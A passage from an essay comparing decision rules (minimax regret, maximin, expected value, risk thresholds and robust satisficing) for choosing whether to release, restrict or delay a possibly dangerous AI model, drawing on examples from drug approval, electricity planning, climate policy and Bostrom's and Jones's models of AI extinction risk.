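Defenders of the rule value it partly because, unlike maximin, it counts forgone benefits as well as harms. If the value of a harmless release in the original two-column table rose from 100 to more than 150, and the other payoffs stayed the same, Restrict's largest regret would exceed 90 and the rule would select Release.

This makes the rule fairer to the hospitals that could have used the model to patch their systems, but it also makes exaggerated benefits as influential as exaggerated harms. The rule doesn't discount a benefit for being unlikely. If a developer gets a wildly optimistic scenario onto the list, perhaps one in which the model cures several diseases, that scenario alone could make Release the recommended choice.

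Minimax regret also requires no probabilities. Manski argues that many people can't honestly supply them, and that statisticians who offer a standard set of starting probabilities for such cases disagree about which set to use, even though the choice affects the decision. Minimax regret may also appeal to a public official whose decision will cost some firms a lot of money, because it is a clear procedure that doesn't depend on the official's own estimate of the odds, which those firms could call biased.

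Minimax regret still implies a probability of danger. Suppose the company may choose at random between options. Choosing Release with a 10% chance and Restrict with a 90% chance lowers the largest average regret from 40 to 36, the minimum possible. Someone who maximised expected value and put the probability of danger at exactly 40% would be willing to make the same choice, because Release and Restrict are tied at that probability. Lim and Park give the general version of this result, which is a counterpart to Wald's. In this table, minimax regret amounts to treating the probability of danger as 40%, rather than treating danger as certain, as maximin does.

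The 40% comes entirely from the payoffs, so it would change if they did, even if the evidence about the model stayed the same. It is the probability at which someone who knew the odds, but not the true scenario, would still have the most to regret. The company doesn't have to believe it, which is the reply to a critic who might reasonably ask why a company should act on a probability that nobody has any evidence for.

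I think the strongest argument is that a low largest regret is easy to defend afterwards. If the company chooses Restrict, critics can say that it gave up 40 points if the model proves harmless, or that it lost 30 by not choosing Delay if the model proves dangerous. They can't truthfully say that it lost 90 or 100. Even if critics later produce a good estimate of the odds, the expected value of Restrict will be at most 40 points below that of the best option, whatever the estimate is.

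That defence works only if the critics accept the payoffs and the list of scenarios. It is also weaker if the company had good probabilities at the time and didn't use them. With a 1% chance of danger, Release has an expected value of 98 and Restrict has 59. Minimax regret still selects Restrict, and a company that knew the odds would struggle to explain why it gave up 39 points of expected value.

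### Regret as a measure and as a feeling

"Regret" here refers not to remorse but to how far a choice falls short of the best one in a given scenario. Manski points out that a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every scenario.

Psychologists and economists also study regret as a feeling. In 1982 David Bell used it to explain some puzzling choices, proposing that people will give up some expected money to avoid discovering that another option would have been better. Anderson and Zachary note that researchers still disagree about how well the evidence supports theories of this kind. If the theories are right, they may explain why minimax regret appeals to people, but they wouldn't show that it is a good rule.

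The regret people feel and the regret the rule measures can differ a lot in decisions about AI. If the company releases the model and criminals use it to disable a hospital, its directors will probably feel terrible. If it delays a harmless model and criminals disable a hospital through a flaw the model would have found, the directors may never learn that they could have prevented it. They would then feel no regret, although the measured regret is 100. A board that tried only to avoid feeling regret would be biased towards delay, because the harm from a release is easier to trace.

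### What Stoye's axioms establish

A rule can give sensible answers on one table and silly ones on the next, so theorists also look for the general principles, or axioms, that imply it. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, the economist Jörg Stoye (2011) brings together several earlier attempts to do this for minimax regret and compares them in a single framework. According to Anderson and Zachary, he gives eight axioms, and anyone who accepts all eight has to use minimax regret.

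In another article, published in *Theory and Decision*, Stoye (2011) showed that independence is the axiom that separates minimax regret from maximin. Under independence, if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when a coin toss decides whether you get your choice or some third option, C. Suppose A pays 10 in one scenario and 0 in another, while B pays 1 in both. Maximin ranks B above A because B's worst payoff is 1 and A's is 0.

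If we add the coin toss, and C yields 0 in the first scenario and 10 in the second, choosing A gives an average of 5 in both scenarios, while choosing B gives 0.5 in the first and 5.5 in the second. A is now the better choice under maximin, although the coin has nothing to do with the merits of A and B. Under minimax regret, A is better with or without the coin. Its largest regret is 1 without the coin and 0.5 with it, and B's is 9 without the coin and 4.5 with it. Because C is part of both choices, it cancels out when we calculate regrets, as the cyberwar did.

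Supporters of maximin can reply that the coin toss creates a hedge. A is risky by itself, but combining it with C gives the same average result in both scenarios, and someone who doesn't know the odds might reasonably value that. Whether to accept independence is therefore close to the original question of how much a guaranteed minimum matters.

Another of the axioms is symmetry, which *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) also lists among Stoye's conditions for the version of the rule without probabilities. Roughly, it requires that the scenarios' labels not matter, so no scenario can count as more likely than another. A company with any evidence about which scenario is more likely has a reason to reject symmetry.

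Under a third axiom, adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones only if the new option beats all of them in at least one scenario. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the "decoy effect", in which people are drawn to an option because it appears beside an inferior version. A manager who favours Release can't help it along by proposing a second release plan that is worse in both scenarios. But an added option that is best in some scenario can change the ranking of the others, even if nobody chooses it. Stoye treats such changes as the behavioural sign that a person faces unknown odds. Someone who maximised expected value with settled probabilities would never change their ranking this way.

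Anyone who uses minimax regret consistently has to accept its axioms, but that doesn't mean everyone should accept them. *Maximin Safety* replaces one axiom and gets a different rule, which keeps as far as possible from the worst result in each scenario. It argues that this rule is about as reasonable as minimax regret. In the AI table, Restrict is at least 60 points above the worst result in both scenarios, while Release and Delay are each worst in one. The new rule therefore selects Restrict, as minimax regret does, though the two rules don't always agree.

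### Treating part of a population

So far, the company has had to choose one option for everybody. In work that includes *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009), Manski studied decision-makers who can divide people between options. His main example is a health planner with an established treatment and a new one that might be better or worse.

Suppose the old treatment cures 50 patients in every 100, and the new one cures somewhere between 40 and 80. If everyone gets the new treatment and it turns out badly, the planner loses 10 cures per 100 patients. If nobody gets it and it turns out well, the planner loses 30. Let d be the share of patients who get it. The largest regret is then whichever is greater:

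- 30 × (1 − d), if the new treatment is as good as it could be
- 10 × d, if it is as bad as it could be

The first figure falls as d rises and the second grows, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal, at d = 0.75. The planner then loses at most 7.5 cures per 100 patients either way. In general, the best share is the largest possible gain divided by the sum of that gain and the largest possible loss, which here is 30/(30 + 10).

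Minimax regret divides the patients between the two treatments whenever the new one could turn out either better or worse, as long as the total outcome is the sum of the patients' outcomes. Maximin would give nobody the new treatment, and expected value would give every patient the same treatment unless the two were exactly tied.

An obvious objection is that people with the same illness get different treatments. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but some patients would still get the worse treatment. A doctor with one patient may find that hard to accept, while a planner responsible for a million people may see it as sensible diversification. Assigning treatments at random also lets the planner compare them.

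Manski applied the same idea to drug regulation in a proposal for adaptive partial approval, also from 2009. The US Food and Drug Administration normally either approves a new drug or rejects it. While the agency waits for evidence, most patients can't benefit from a good drug, but once it approves a bad drug, a very large number of patients can receive it. Trials may also be too short to measure the outcomes patients care about most, such as survival.

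Under Manski's proposal, the agency would let a manufacturer sell a limited quantity of a promising drug while longer trials continued. It would raise or lower the limit as evidence came in, and make a full decision once the trials had measured the outcomes that matter.

### Staged access to an AI model

We can extend the same arithmetic from medicine to AI. Ignoring Restrict for now, suppose the company can give access to any share d of its potential users, from none (Delay) to all (Release). If both the benefit and the harm grow in proportion to d, the regret is 100 × (1 − d) in the harmless scenario and 90 × d in the dangerous one. The two are equal at d = 100/190, or about 0.53, where the largest regret is about 47, roughly half that of Release or Delay.

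It is still worse than Restrict, whose largest regret is 40. Restrict does better because it vets people or blocks certain functions instead of admitting users at random, and this removes more of the harm than of the benefit. The company could also combine the two approaches by giving full access to a tenth of its users and restricted access to the rest, which would bring the largest regret down to 36. This is the earlier mixture of Release and Restrict, but with users divided into groups instead of one random choice for everybody.

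The case for minimising the largest regret depends on how harm grows with access. Patients taking a drug mostly bear its side effects themselves, so treating half as many people causes roughly half the harm. But one user of an AI system can harm millions of people who never had access to it.

Suppose any access causes the full harm. This could happen if the company published the model's weights to a small group and one member leaked them, or if a single criminal with access could cause the whole disaster. Every share above zero has a payoff of −100 in the dangerous scenario, for a regret of 90. Up to a share of 0.1, the regret from the harmless scenario is at least as large, because nearly everyone is missing out. From 0.1 upward, the largest regret is 90 whatever the share. Full release is at least as good as any partial share in both scenarios, since it brings more benefit for the same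 harm.

In that case, staged access offers no protection. It exposes the public to the full danger while withholding most of the benefit.

Real cases may fall between these two. If the first few users cause 50 of the 90 points of harm and the rest grows in proportion to access, the best share is about 0.36, with a largest regret of about 64. Partial access still helps, but less. The company might do better by admitting its most trustworthy users first. If that made the harm grow with the square of d while the benefit still grew in proportion to d, the best share would be about 0.64 and the largest regret about 36.

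Staged access therefore makes sense only if harm grows with access, preferably slowly at first. A company that proposes it should be able to explain why the hundredth user adds to the danger. Such growth seems plausible for a hosted security tool, if the harm consists of many separate break-ins and the company can watch for misuse. It is much less plausible for a model that could help one person design a dangerous pathogen.

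### How well the rule performs on random tables

Anderson and Zachary compared minimax regret with its main rival, the rule that minimises the largest cost (maximin stated in terms of costs). They used invented problems, each with two equally likely scenarios, three options and six costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3429 under the rival rule and 0.3286 under minimax regret. They estimated the second figure by simulation because an exact calculation was too hard.

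That is an improvement of only about 4%, but no rule could do much better. Someone who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected loss would average 0.325, so minimax regret removes about four-fifths of the avoidable loss from ignoring the odds. The comparison favours minimax regret in one respect, because the scenarios are equally likely. If one had been far more likely, both rules would have ignored that and incurred higher losses as a result.

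### Buying electricity capacity in Great Britain

Planners also use the rule for real decisions, often under the name "least worst regret". Researchers have proposed it for flood defences, waste management and the location of facilities. One of the best documented examples is the British electricity system. Its operator, then called National Grid, had to recommend each year how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. Too little could lead to power cuts, while too much would leave customers paying for power stations they didn't need.

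For the winter of 2019–20, the operator's 2015 report compared 19 scenarios. Five were core scenarios, which described different ways that demand and the electricity system might develop. The other 14 were variations, such as a harsher winter or less renewable generation. The operator calculated the cost of securing x megawatts in each scenario as:

cost = £17,000 × expected unmet demand in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × x

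The operator used a value of £17,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers wanted but didn't get, and a cost of £49,000 for each megawatt of new capacity. If it had known the true scenario, it would have added capacity as long as each extra megawatt prevented at least 2.9 megawatt-hours of unmet demand (£49,000 divided by £17,000). It didn't know, so it calculated regrets and recommended 47.8 gigawatts, the amount whose largest regret across the scenarios was smallest.

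Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme of the 19 scenarios determined that figure. Both came from the 14 variations, not the core scenarios. At 47.8 gigawatts, the regret from securing too little in one equalled the regret from securing too much in the other. The operator could have changed the other 17 without affecting the figure, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

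The operator examined this problem thoroughly in its 2017 report, and that year's recommendation held up. But in 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. The operator had avoided using probabilities, but it still had to make a different difficult judgement about which extreme scenarios to include.

An AI company would have a harder job than the electricity planners, who had a quantity they could adjust smoothly, an agreed price for a power cut and years of data on demand. A successful attack on a hospital has no comparable price, and the company could be much less sure that its scenarios covered what could happen.

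### Climate policy in 2026

The rule doesn't always favour a compromise. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied it to climate policy and ended up near the cautious end of the policies they compared. They built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining:

- five projections of population, economic growth and emissions
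- two climate models
- two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, which differ in when removing carbon from the air becomes feasible
- five estimates of the damage from warming

For each of 100 models, the researchers worked out the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were true. They then tested each of these 100 policies in every model and calculated the regret for all 10,000 combinations. The policy with the smallest maximum regret cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies took longer. For comparison, the researchers also found the policy with the highest expected welfare when every model had equal weight. It reached zero emissions nearly thirty years later.

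The difference arises because emitting too much carbon is a worse mistake than emitting too little. When a policy led to emissions about 500 billion tonnes of carbon above the ideal, the average regret was around four times as high, and the largest regret about fifteen times as high, as when emissions were the same amount below it. Most of the worst cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth instead of reducing output one year at a time. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averaged 2.2°C across the models and never exceeded 2.6°C, while some other combinations of policy and model reached 5°C.

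The thirty-year gap may overstate the effect of regret aversion. Rennels and colleagues also identified the candidate with the lowest average regret, and it too reached zero emissions in 2050. But minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, so this candidate should have resembled the equal-weight policy. One difference is that the researchers chose the candidate from their list of 100 but could design the equal-weight policy from scratch, so the limited list may explain at least some of the gap. The study also assumes that policymakers pick a path at the start and never revise it, which probably makes an early mistake look more damaging than it would be in practice.

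Even so, the lopsided regrets explain why the rule can favour strong precautions in one field and not in another. In the climate models, the largest regrets come from doing too little to prevent harm. In the AI table, the largest regret comes from delaying a harmless model, which counts against Delay. Even if releasing a dangerous model lost 1,000 points, the rule would switch from Restrict to Delay only if Restrict also became much more harmful, with a payoff below −110 in the dangerous scenario.

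## The case for weighing outcomes by their estimated probability

Minimax regret selects Restrict in the AI table whether the chance of danger is 90% or one in a million, and maximin selects Delay in both cases. Supporters of expected value consider this the main fault of both rules. It would be odd if learning that danger is a thousand times less likely than feared could never change a company's decision.

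Suppose that releasing a dangerous model loses X points instead of 100 and that the other payoffs stay the same. If p is the probability of danger, Release has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − Xp and Restrict has an expected value of 60(1 − p) − 40p, so Release is better when X is below 40/p. The regret from releasing a dangerous model is X − 10 and the regret from restricting a harmless one is 40, so minimax regret selects Release only when X is below 50, whatever p is.

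| Probability of danger | Expected value prefers Release to Restrict if X is below | Minimax regret selects Release if X is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 50 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 50 |
| 10% | 400 | 50 |
| 40% | 100 | 50 |

Minimax regret doesn't use p, while expected value uses p without accounting for how reliable the estimate is. A probability of 1% counts the same whether it comes from ten thousand similar releases or from a guess. Suppose X is 3,900 and the company estimates a 1% chance of danger. Releasing the model then has an expected value 1 point higher than restricting it. If the true chance is 2%, releasing is 38 points worse on average.

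Expected value makes good use of new evidence. Suppose a company initially estimates a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, faces the original payoffs, and can run the test that is wrong 10% of the time. A "harmless" result lowers the estimate to about 5%, and the company releases the model. A "dangerous" result raises it to about 79%, and the company delays. The company therefore has a reason to run the test, unlike one using maximin.

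### What Savage's axioms require

In 1954, three years after he suggested minimax regret, Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics*, which gave seven axioms for consistent choice. Leaving out two that are mostly technical, they say roughly this:

- The chooser can rank any two options, and the rankings fit together, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If two options have the same outcome in some scenarios, only the other scenarios matter to the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
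- Someone who prefers one outcome to another does so in every scenario.
- Someone who would rather bet on danger than on harmlessness for a prize of $10 would also do so for $1,000.
- If A is better than B, it remains better when a disaster replaces A's outcome in a sufficiently unlikely case.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven of his postulates chooses as if they had given every event a single probability and every outcome a utility, and then picked the option with the highest expected utility. They don't have to do the arithmetic, or even know that they are following the rule.

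Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out.

Maximin violates the sure-thing principle. An extinction scenario with the same payoff for every option shouldn't affect the choice between Release and Delay, but under maximin, adding one turns a clear preference for Delay into a tie. Minimax regret isn't affected by such a scenario, but its ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. If X is 60 and the company can only release or restrict, the largest regret is 20 for releasing and 40 for restricting, so it releases. If it can also delay, the largest regret for releasing rises to 50 and the figure for restricting stays at 40, so the company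 restricts, even though it doesn't choose to delay.

These are real drawbacks, but people can reasonably refuse to accept the axioms. Someone with no idea whether a model helps attackers more than defenders may be unable to rank Release against Restrict, and the ranking axiom doesn't tell them how. Ellsberg reported that when he tested Savage on the kind of choices he had devised, Savage himself wanted to keep preferences that broke the sure-thing principle. Anyone who believes that any chance of extinction, however small, is unacceptable will reject the axiom about unlikely disasters.

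Probabilities can also be consistent without being accurate. A board that wants to launch its product and convinces itself that the chance of danger is one in a million can still satisfy every axiom.

### Probabilities hidden in a choice

Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that a company would still be relying on a probability of danger, p, even if it said it had no estimate and preferred to leave p out of the discussion. People who insist that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still go to work, which they wouldn't do if they thought an attack likely. Officials can't avoid choosing either, because doing nothing is also a policy and amounts to a bet that action isn't worth its cost.

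A related argument, the Dutch book, is meant to show that ignoring the laws of probability costs money. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the model is dangerous, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it is harmless. Buying both costs $1.20 and is certain to return only $1. The usual objection is that a sensible person can decline strange bets. Phillips-Robins accepts that people can decline a bet but points out that they can't avoid making decisions.

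An observer can infer a probability from the company's choice only by assuming that the company maximises expected value, which is the point in dispute. In the original AI table, someone who maximises expected value and chooses Restrict must put the chance of danger between 40% and 67%. But the company may have chosen Restrict to limit its largest regret, in which case the choice reveals nothing about what it believes.

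It is easier to accept the weaker claim that people should be willing to discuss how likely the danger is when their choice would be a bad one outside a certain range of probabilities. If a calculation shows that restricting a model is a good choice only when danger is at least 40% likely, people will know to ask the company restricting it why it is acting as if the danger were that likely. The company may have a good answer.

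Elster's objection still applies to the answer, since nobody would act on a political scientist's estimate of the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Phillips-Robins responds that people should replace bad estimates with better ones, and that the biases that distort probability estimates also distort precautionary instincts. This is a good reply where better estimates are available, but experts disagree about whether catastrophic AI risk is such a case.

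### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses expected value to ask when people should launch an AI far more capable than humans if they care only about those alive today, a restriction that philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Waiting is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day.

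His simplest model has two options, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy when:

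(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That figure depends almost entirely on the life expectancy of 1,400 years after success. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

A choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's second model, the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks by a constant proportion each year. People meanwhile die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks, the best time to launch is:

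t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, the best time is now. The formula gives the following delays:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the yearly chance of death (2.5%) multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed. The multiplication is needed because people who die while waiting miss out on a long life only if the launch would have succeeded. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then in the model, launching is best once the risk falls to about 19%. If it removes half, the threshold is about 3%. If it removes only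 1%, launching is best at any risk up to 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Many people would find it disturbing that slow progress on safety favors launching sooner.

Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people care less about years in the distant future, the long lives that follow a successful launch are worth less, so waiting becomes more attractive. With a discount rate of 3% a year and safety work that removes 10% of the risk annually, the delay for a starting risk of 20% grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, that delay disappears.

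He also allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. This makes the model only slightly more cautious, partly because the level of risk aversion he takes from health economics is mild. If lifespans were exactly 40 and 1,400 years, this adjustment would lower the break-even risk in the simplest model from 97% to about 93%.

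The last main change concerns when safety work is most productive. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system and use it in their research. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that capability quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the AI table, this is an argument for a short Delay at the end of development, not for slowing down at the start.

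### Replies to Bostrom

Critics object most strongly to leaving out future people. If everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards, but this adds no loss in the model. Suppose the survival of future generations mattered nine times as much as long lives for everyone now alive, and that waiting didn't reduce its value. With a starting risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, the best delay would grow from 9.4 years to about 38. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile as long as they reduce the risk of extinction.

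A defender can say that working out what one moral view implies is useful even for people who only partly hold it, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. But spending less on future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Many living people also want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and a sum of life-years leaves out those wishes.

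The result also depends on the assumption that long lives require superintelligence. If medicine could slow ageing without it, a much longer delay would be acceptable. Bostrom agrees, and says even the prospect of such a breakthrough might justify launching in 50 years instead of soon. He tests the effect of lower death rates but doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is. Other critics point out that a failed launch might lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which would lower the acceptable risk.

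The 97% figure is the risk at which one group's life expectancy would be the same with or without a launch, in a model that offers no chance to wait. It therefore doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists ways in which a badly designed pause could backfire. He also notes that the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young, who have more time to wait for better odds.

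### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses the same rule but often gets much more cautious results, because he starts with income instead of lifespan. In his first model, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a small chance, δ, of killing everyone. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10% divided by δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 a person, so a year of life is currently worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

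If δ is 1%, society should stop when the value reaches 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and society should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If δ is 2%, society should stop when the value reaches 5, but it is already 6, so society shouldn't start. Jones made up both values of δ, and experts can't say which is closer to the truth.

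Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster than this. They measure the speed with a number, γ, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling however much people consume, and with Jones's figures an average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum. With γ at 2 and δ at 1%, society should run the AI for four and a half years and accept a total risk of 4%.

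His second model is closer to a decision about release. In it, society either adopts the AI or doesn't, and the danger comes all at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

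Longer lives make so much difference because their value doesn't diminish the way the value of extra consumption does. A lower death rate and a chance of extinction both change how likely a person is to be alive next year, so people can trade one directly against the other.

This explains most of the difference between Jones's 2% and Bostrom's 97%. Both calculate expected value. An economist who expects AI to bring mainly better goods and services should accept very little risk of extinction, while one who expects it to bring centuries of extra life may accept a lot. Placing more weight on the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones lowered the discount rate and assumed infinite consumption, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 fell to 3.1% if AI didn't lengthen lives but rose to 91% if it did, because future generations would also live longer.

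Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in either case. Jones mentions this as a limitation. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks should be lower.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) favors using values of γ above 1 for society as a whole, but notes that a few people with unusually little aversion to risk may make the decision. They could calculate expected value correctly, using their own risk preferences, and accept a gamble that most people would refuse.

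The same methods can show how much to spend on safety. If saving a life is valued at $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most of his scenarios, even when he placed no value on future generations. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and in some scenarios the justified spending exceeds 20% of GDP. It is uncertain how much good the money would do, but the result doesn't require a high probability of disaster.

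### Break-even analysis in regulation

Regulators use expected value in the form of cost-benefit analysis, sometimes without an exact probability. In break-even analysis, they work out what would have to be true for a policy to be worth its cost, then judge whether that is plausible. In the AI table with X at 1,000, Release and Restrict have the same expected value when p is 4%. The company doesn't need to know p exactly if its advisers agree that it is well above 4%, or agree that it is well below.

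In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein gives two examples of decisions that don't require even a rough probability. In the first, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In the second, a technology does $500 million of harm and brings benefits of at least $600 million, and perhaps as much as $500 billion, so officials shouldn't ban it.

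The method fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap. If a technology's costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, and nobody can say which values are more likely, no break-even point helps. Many decisions about advanced AI are probably closer to this case than to the cybersecurity regulation.

US federal agencies follow a White House document called Circular A-4 when they do cost-benefit analysis. Its 2003 version lets them present several scenarios without probabilities when the science is too uncertain. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, objects that this version gives agencies no guidance on how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. He recommends several methods, including one much like the Hurwicz rule. He likes that elected or appointed officials would have to choose the optimism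 weight themselves, instead of leaving that judgement inside a technical model.

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to keep estimating probabilities, but also to make a qualitative case in ordinary language whenever a policy affects the risk of catastrophe.

Extreme events are often more common than standard models predict. If monthly changes in American share prices since 1871 had followed a bell curve, the largest rise would have been about 16%, but it was 50%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that when the chance of extreme damage shrinks slowly enough as the damage grows, the expected loss can be infinite under ordinary assumptions. This would imply that society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention. Analysts can avoid this result by capping the loss at the value of human extinction, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

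Weighing outcomes by probability can also let a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins cites a minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as a loss of $600 million. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth, and a regulator who applied this calculation literally might have banned them.

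Ignoring all small probabilities isn't a satisfactory solution. Most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for saving vastly more lives. If they keep accepting such trades, they end up with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number, and it is hard to say at which step they should have stopped. Phillips-Robins suggests being more sceptical of an estimate the larger the benefit it claims. An estimate that a policy will save billions of lives may be more likely to contain a mistake than an estimate that it will save ten.

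Asking for a plausible story as well as a number seems sensible. It would have helped a regulator dismiss the fears about particle accelerators, and it would make an AI company explain how a model could lead to the disaster in its calculations. But people find familiar disasters easier to describe than new ones, so a regulator who was too strict about the story could neglect the unprecedented risks that Phillips-Robins wants agencies to take seriously.

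### Numerical limits on risk

Some industries decide in advance how much risk they will accept. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

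*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that AI companies set limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept. For example, a company might promise that its model will raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. At the time, companies didn't appear to have any clear limits of this kind. Sixteen of them had promised at a summit in South Korea to define intolerable risk, but they could do this by describing a model's capabilities, without mentioning a probability.

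A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to accept a risk just because it has already built the product. It also ties safety rules to the harm people care about. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a company with a strict limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and relying on tests of those capabilities for most decisions. If risk estimates improved, the limits could play a larger role.

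Choosing the limit requires judging the benefits of release. In the AI table, Release is worth choosing over Restrict only if the probability of danger is at most 40/X, so the limit would be 4% if X were 1,000 and 0.1% if X were 40,000. If the benefits were smaller, both limits would be lower. Companies that expect large profits may be poor judges of those benefits, which is one reason to prefer limits set by regulators.

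The unit used for a risk limit also matters. Under a limit of 1% per release, a company that made ten releases a year at the limit would have an almost 10% chance of at least one disaster that year, if the risks were independent. Aviation avoids this problem by measuring risk per flight-hour, but AI has no agreed equivalent.

It isn't clear whether any AI developer has since adopted a limit based on probability. Even a strict list of dangerous capabilities wouldn't count as one unless the developer also stated the highest probability of a particular harm that it would accept.

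## The case for an acceptable result across many futures

Setting a limit on risk still requires someone to estimate a probability. Under robust satisficing, decision-makers instead set a minimum acceptable outcome and look for a policy that meets it in as many futures as possible.

The "good enough" standard goes back to Herbert Simon, who studied how people choose when they can't examine every option. In a 1955 article he described a seller who doesn't know what the next buyer will offer, decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. The seller may miss a better offer but avoids the effort of searching for one.

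*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing, instead of maximising utility, as the standard for rational choice under deep uncertainty. Simon defended satisficing as a way to save effort by ending a search early, but robust satisficing needs a different defence. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) points out that someone using it compares options that are all in view at once, so stopping early saves no effort. Likewise, a company choosing among Release, Restrict and Delay already knows its options.

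### What the floor decides

Suppose the company in the AI table sets a floor, the lowest payoff it will accept. It chooses the option that meets the floor in the most scenarios, and if several tie, it picks the one with the highest best-case payoff.

| Floor | Options that meet it in both scenarios | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | Release, Restrict, Delay | Release |
| −50 | Restrict, Delay | Restrict |
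| −20 | Delay | Delay |
| −5 | None | Release |

A floor of −50 excludes Release, and Restrict then beats Delay because it could yield 60, while Delay yields at most 0. A floor of −20 leaves only Delay. With a floor of −5, every option passes in the harmless scenario and fails in the dangerous one, so the tie-break picks Release. A board that demanded slightly more safety than any option could provide would therefore end up with the most dangerous option, unless it lowered the floor or found a better option.

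The company no longer needs a probability of danger, but its advisers can now argue about the floor, and whoever sets the floor can get any of the three results. That argument may still be easier to settle. AI experts have no special authority on how large a loss the public should have to bear, so elected officials could reasonably decide that. The experts would still have to estimate the payoffs.

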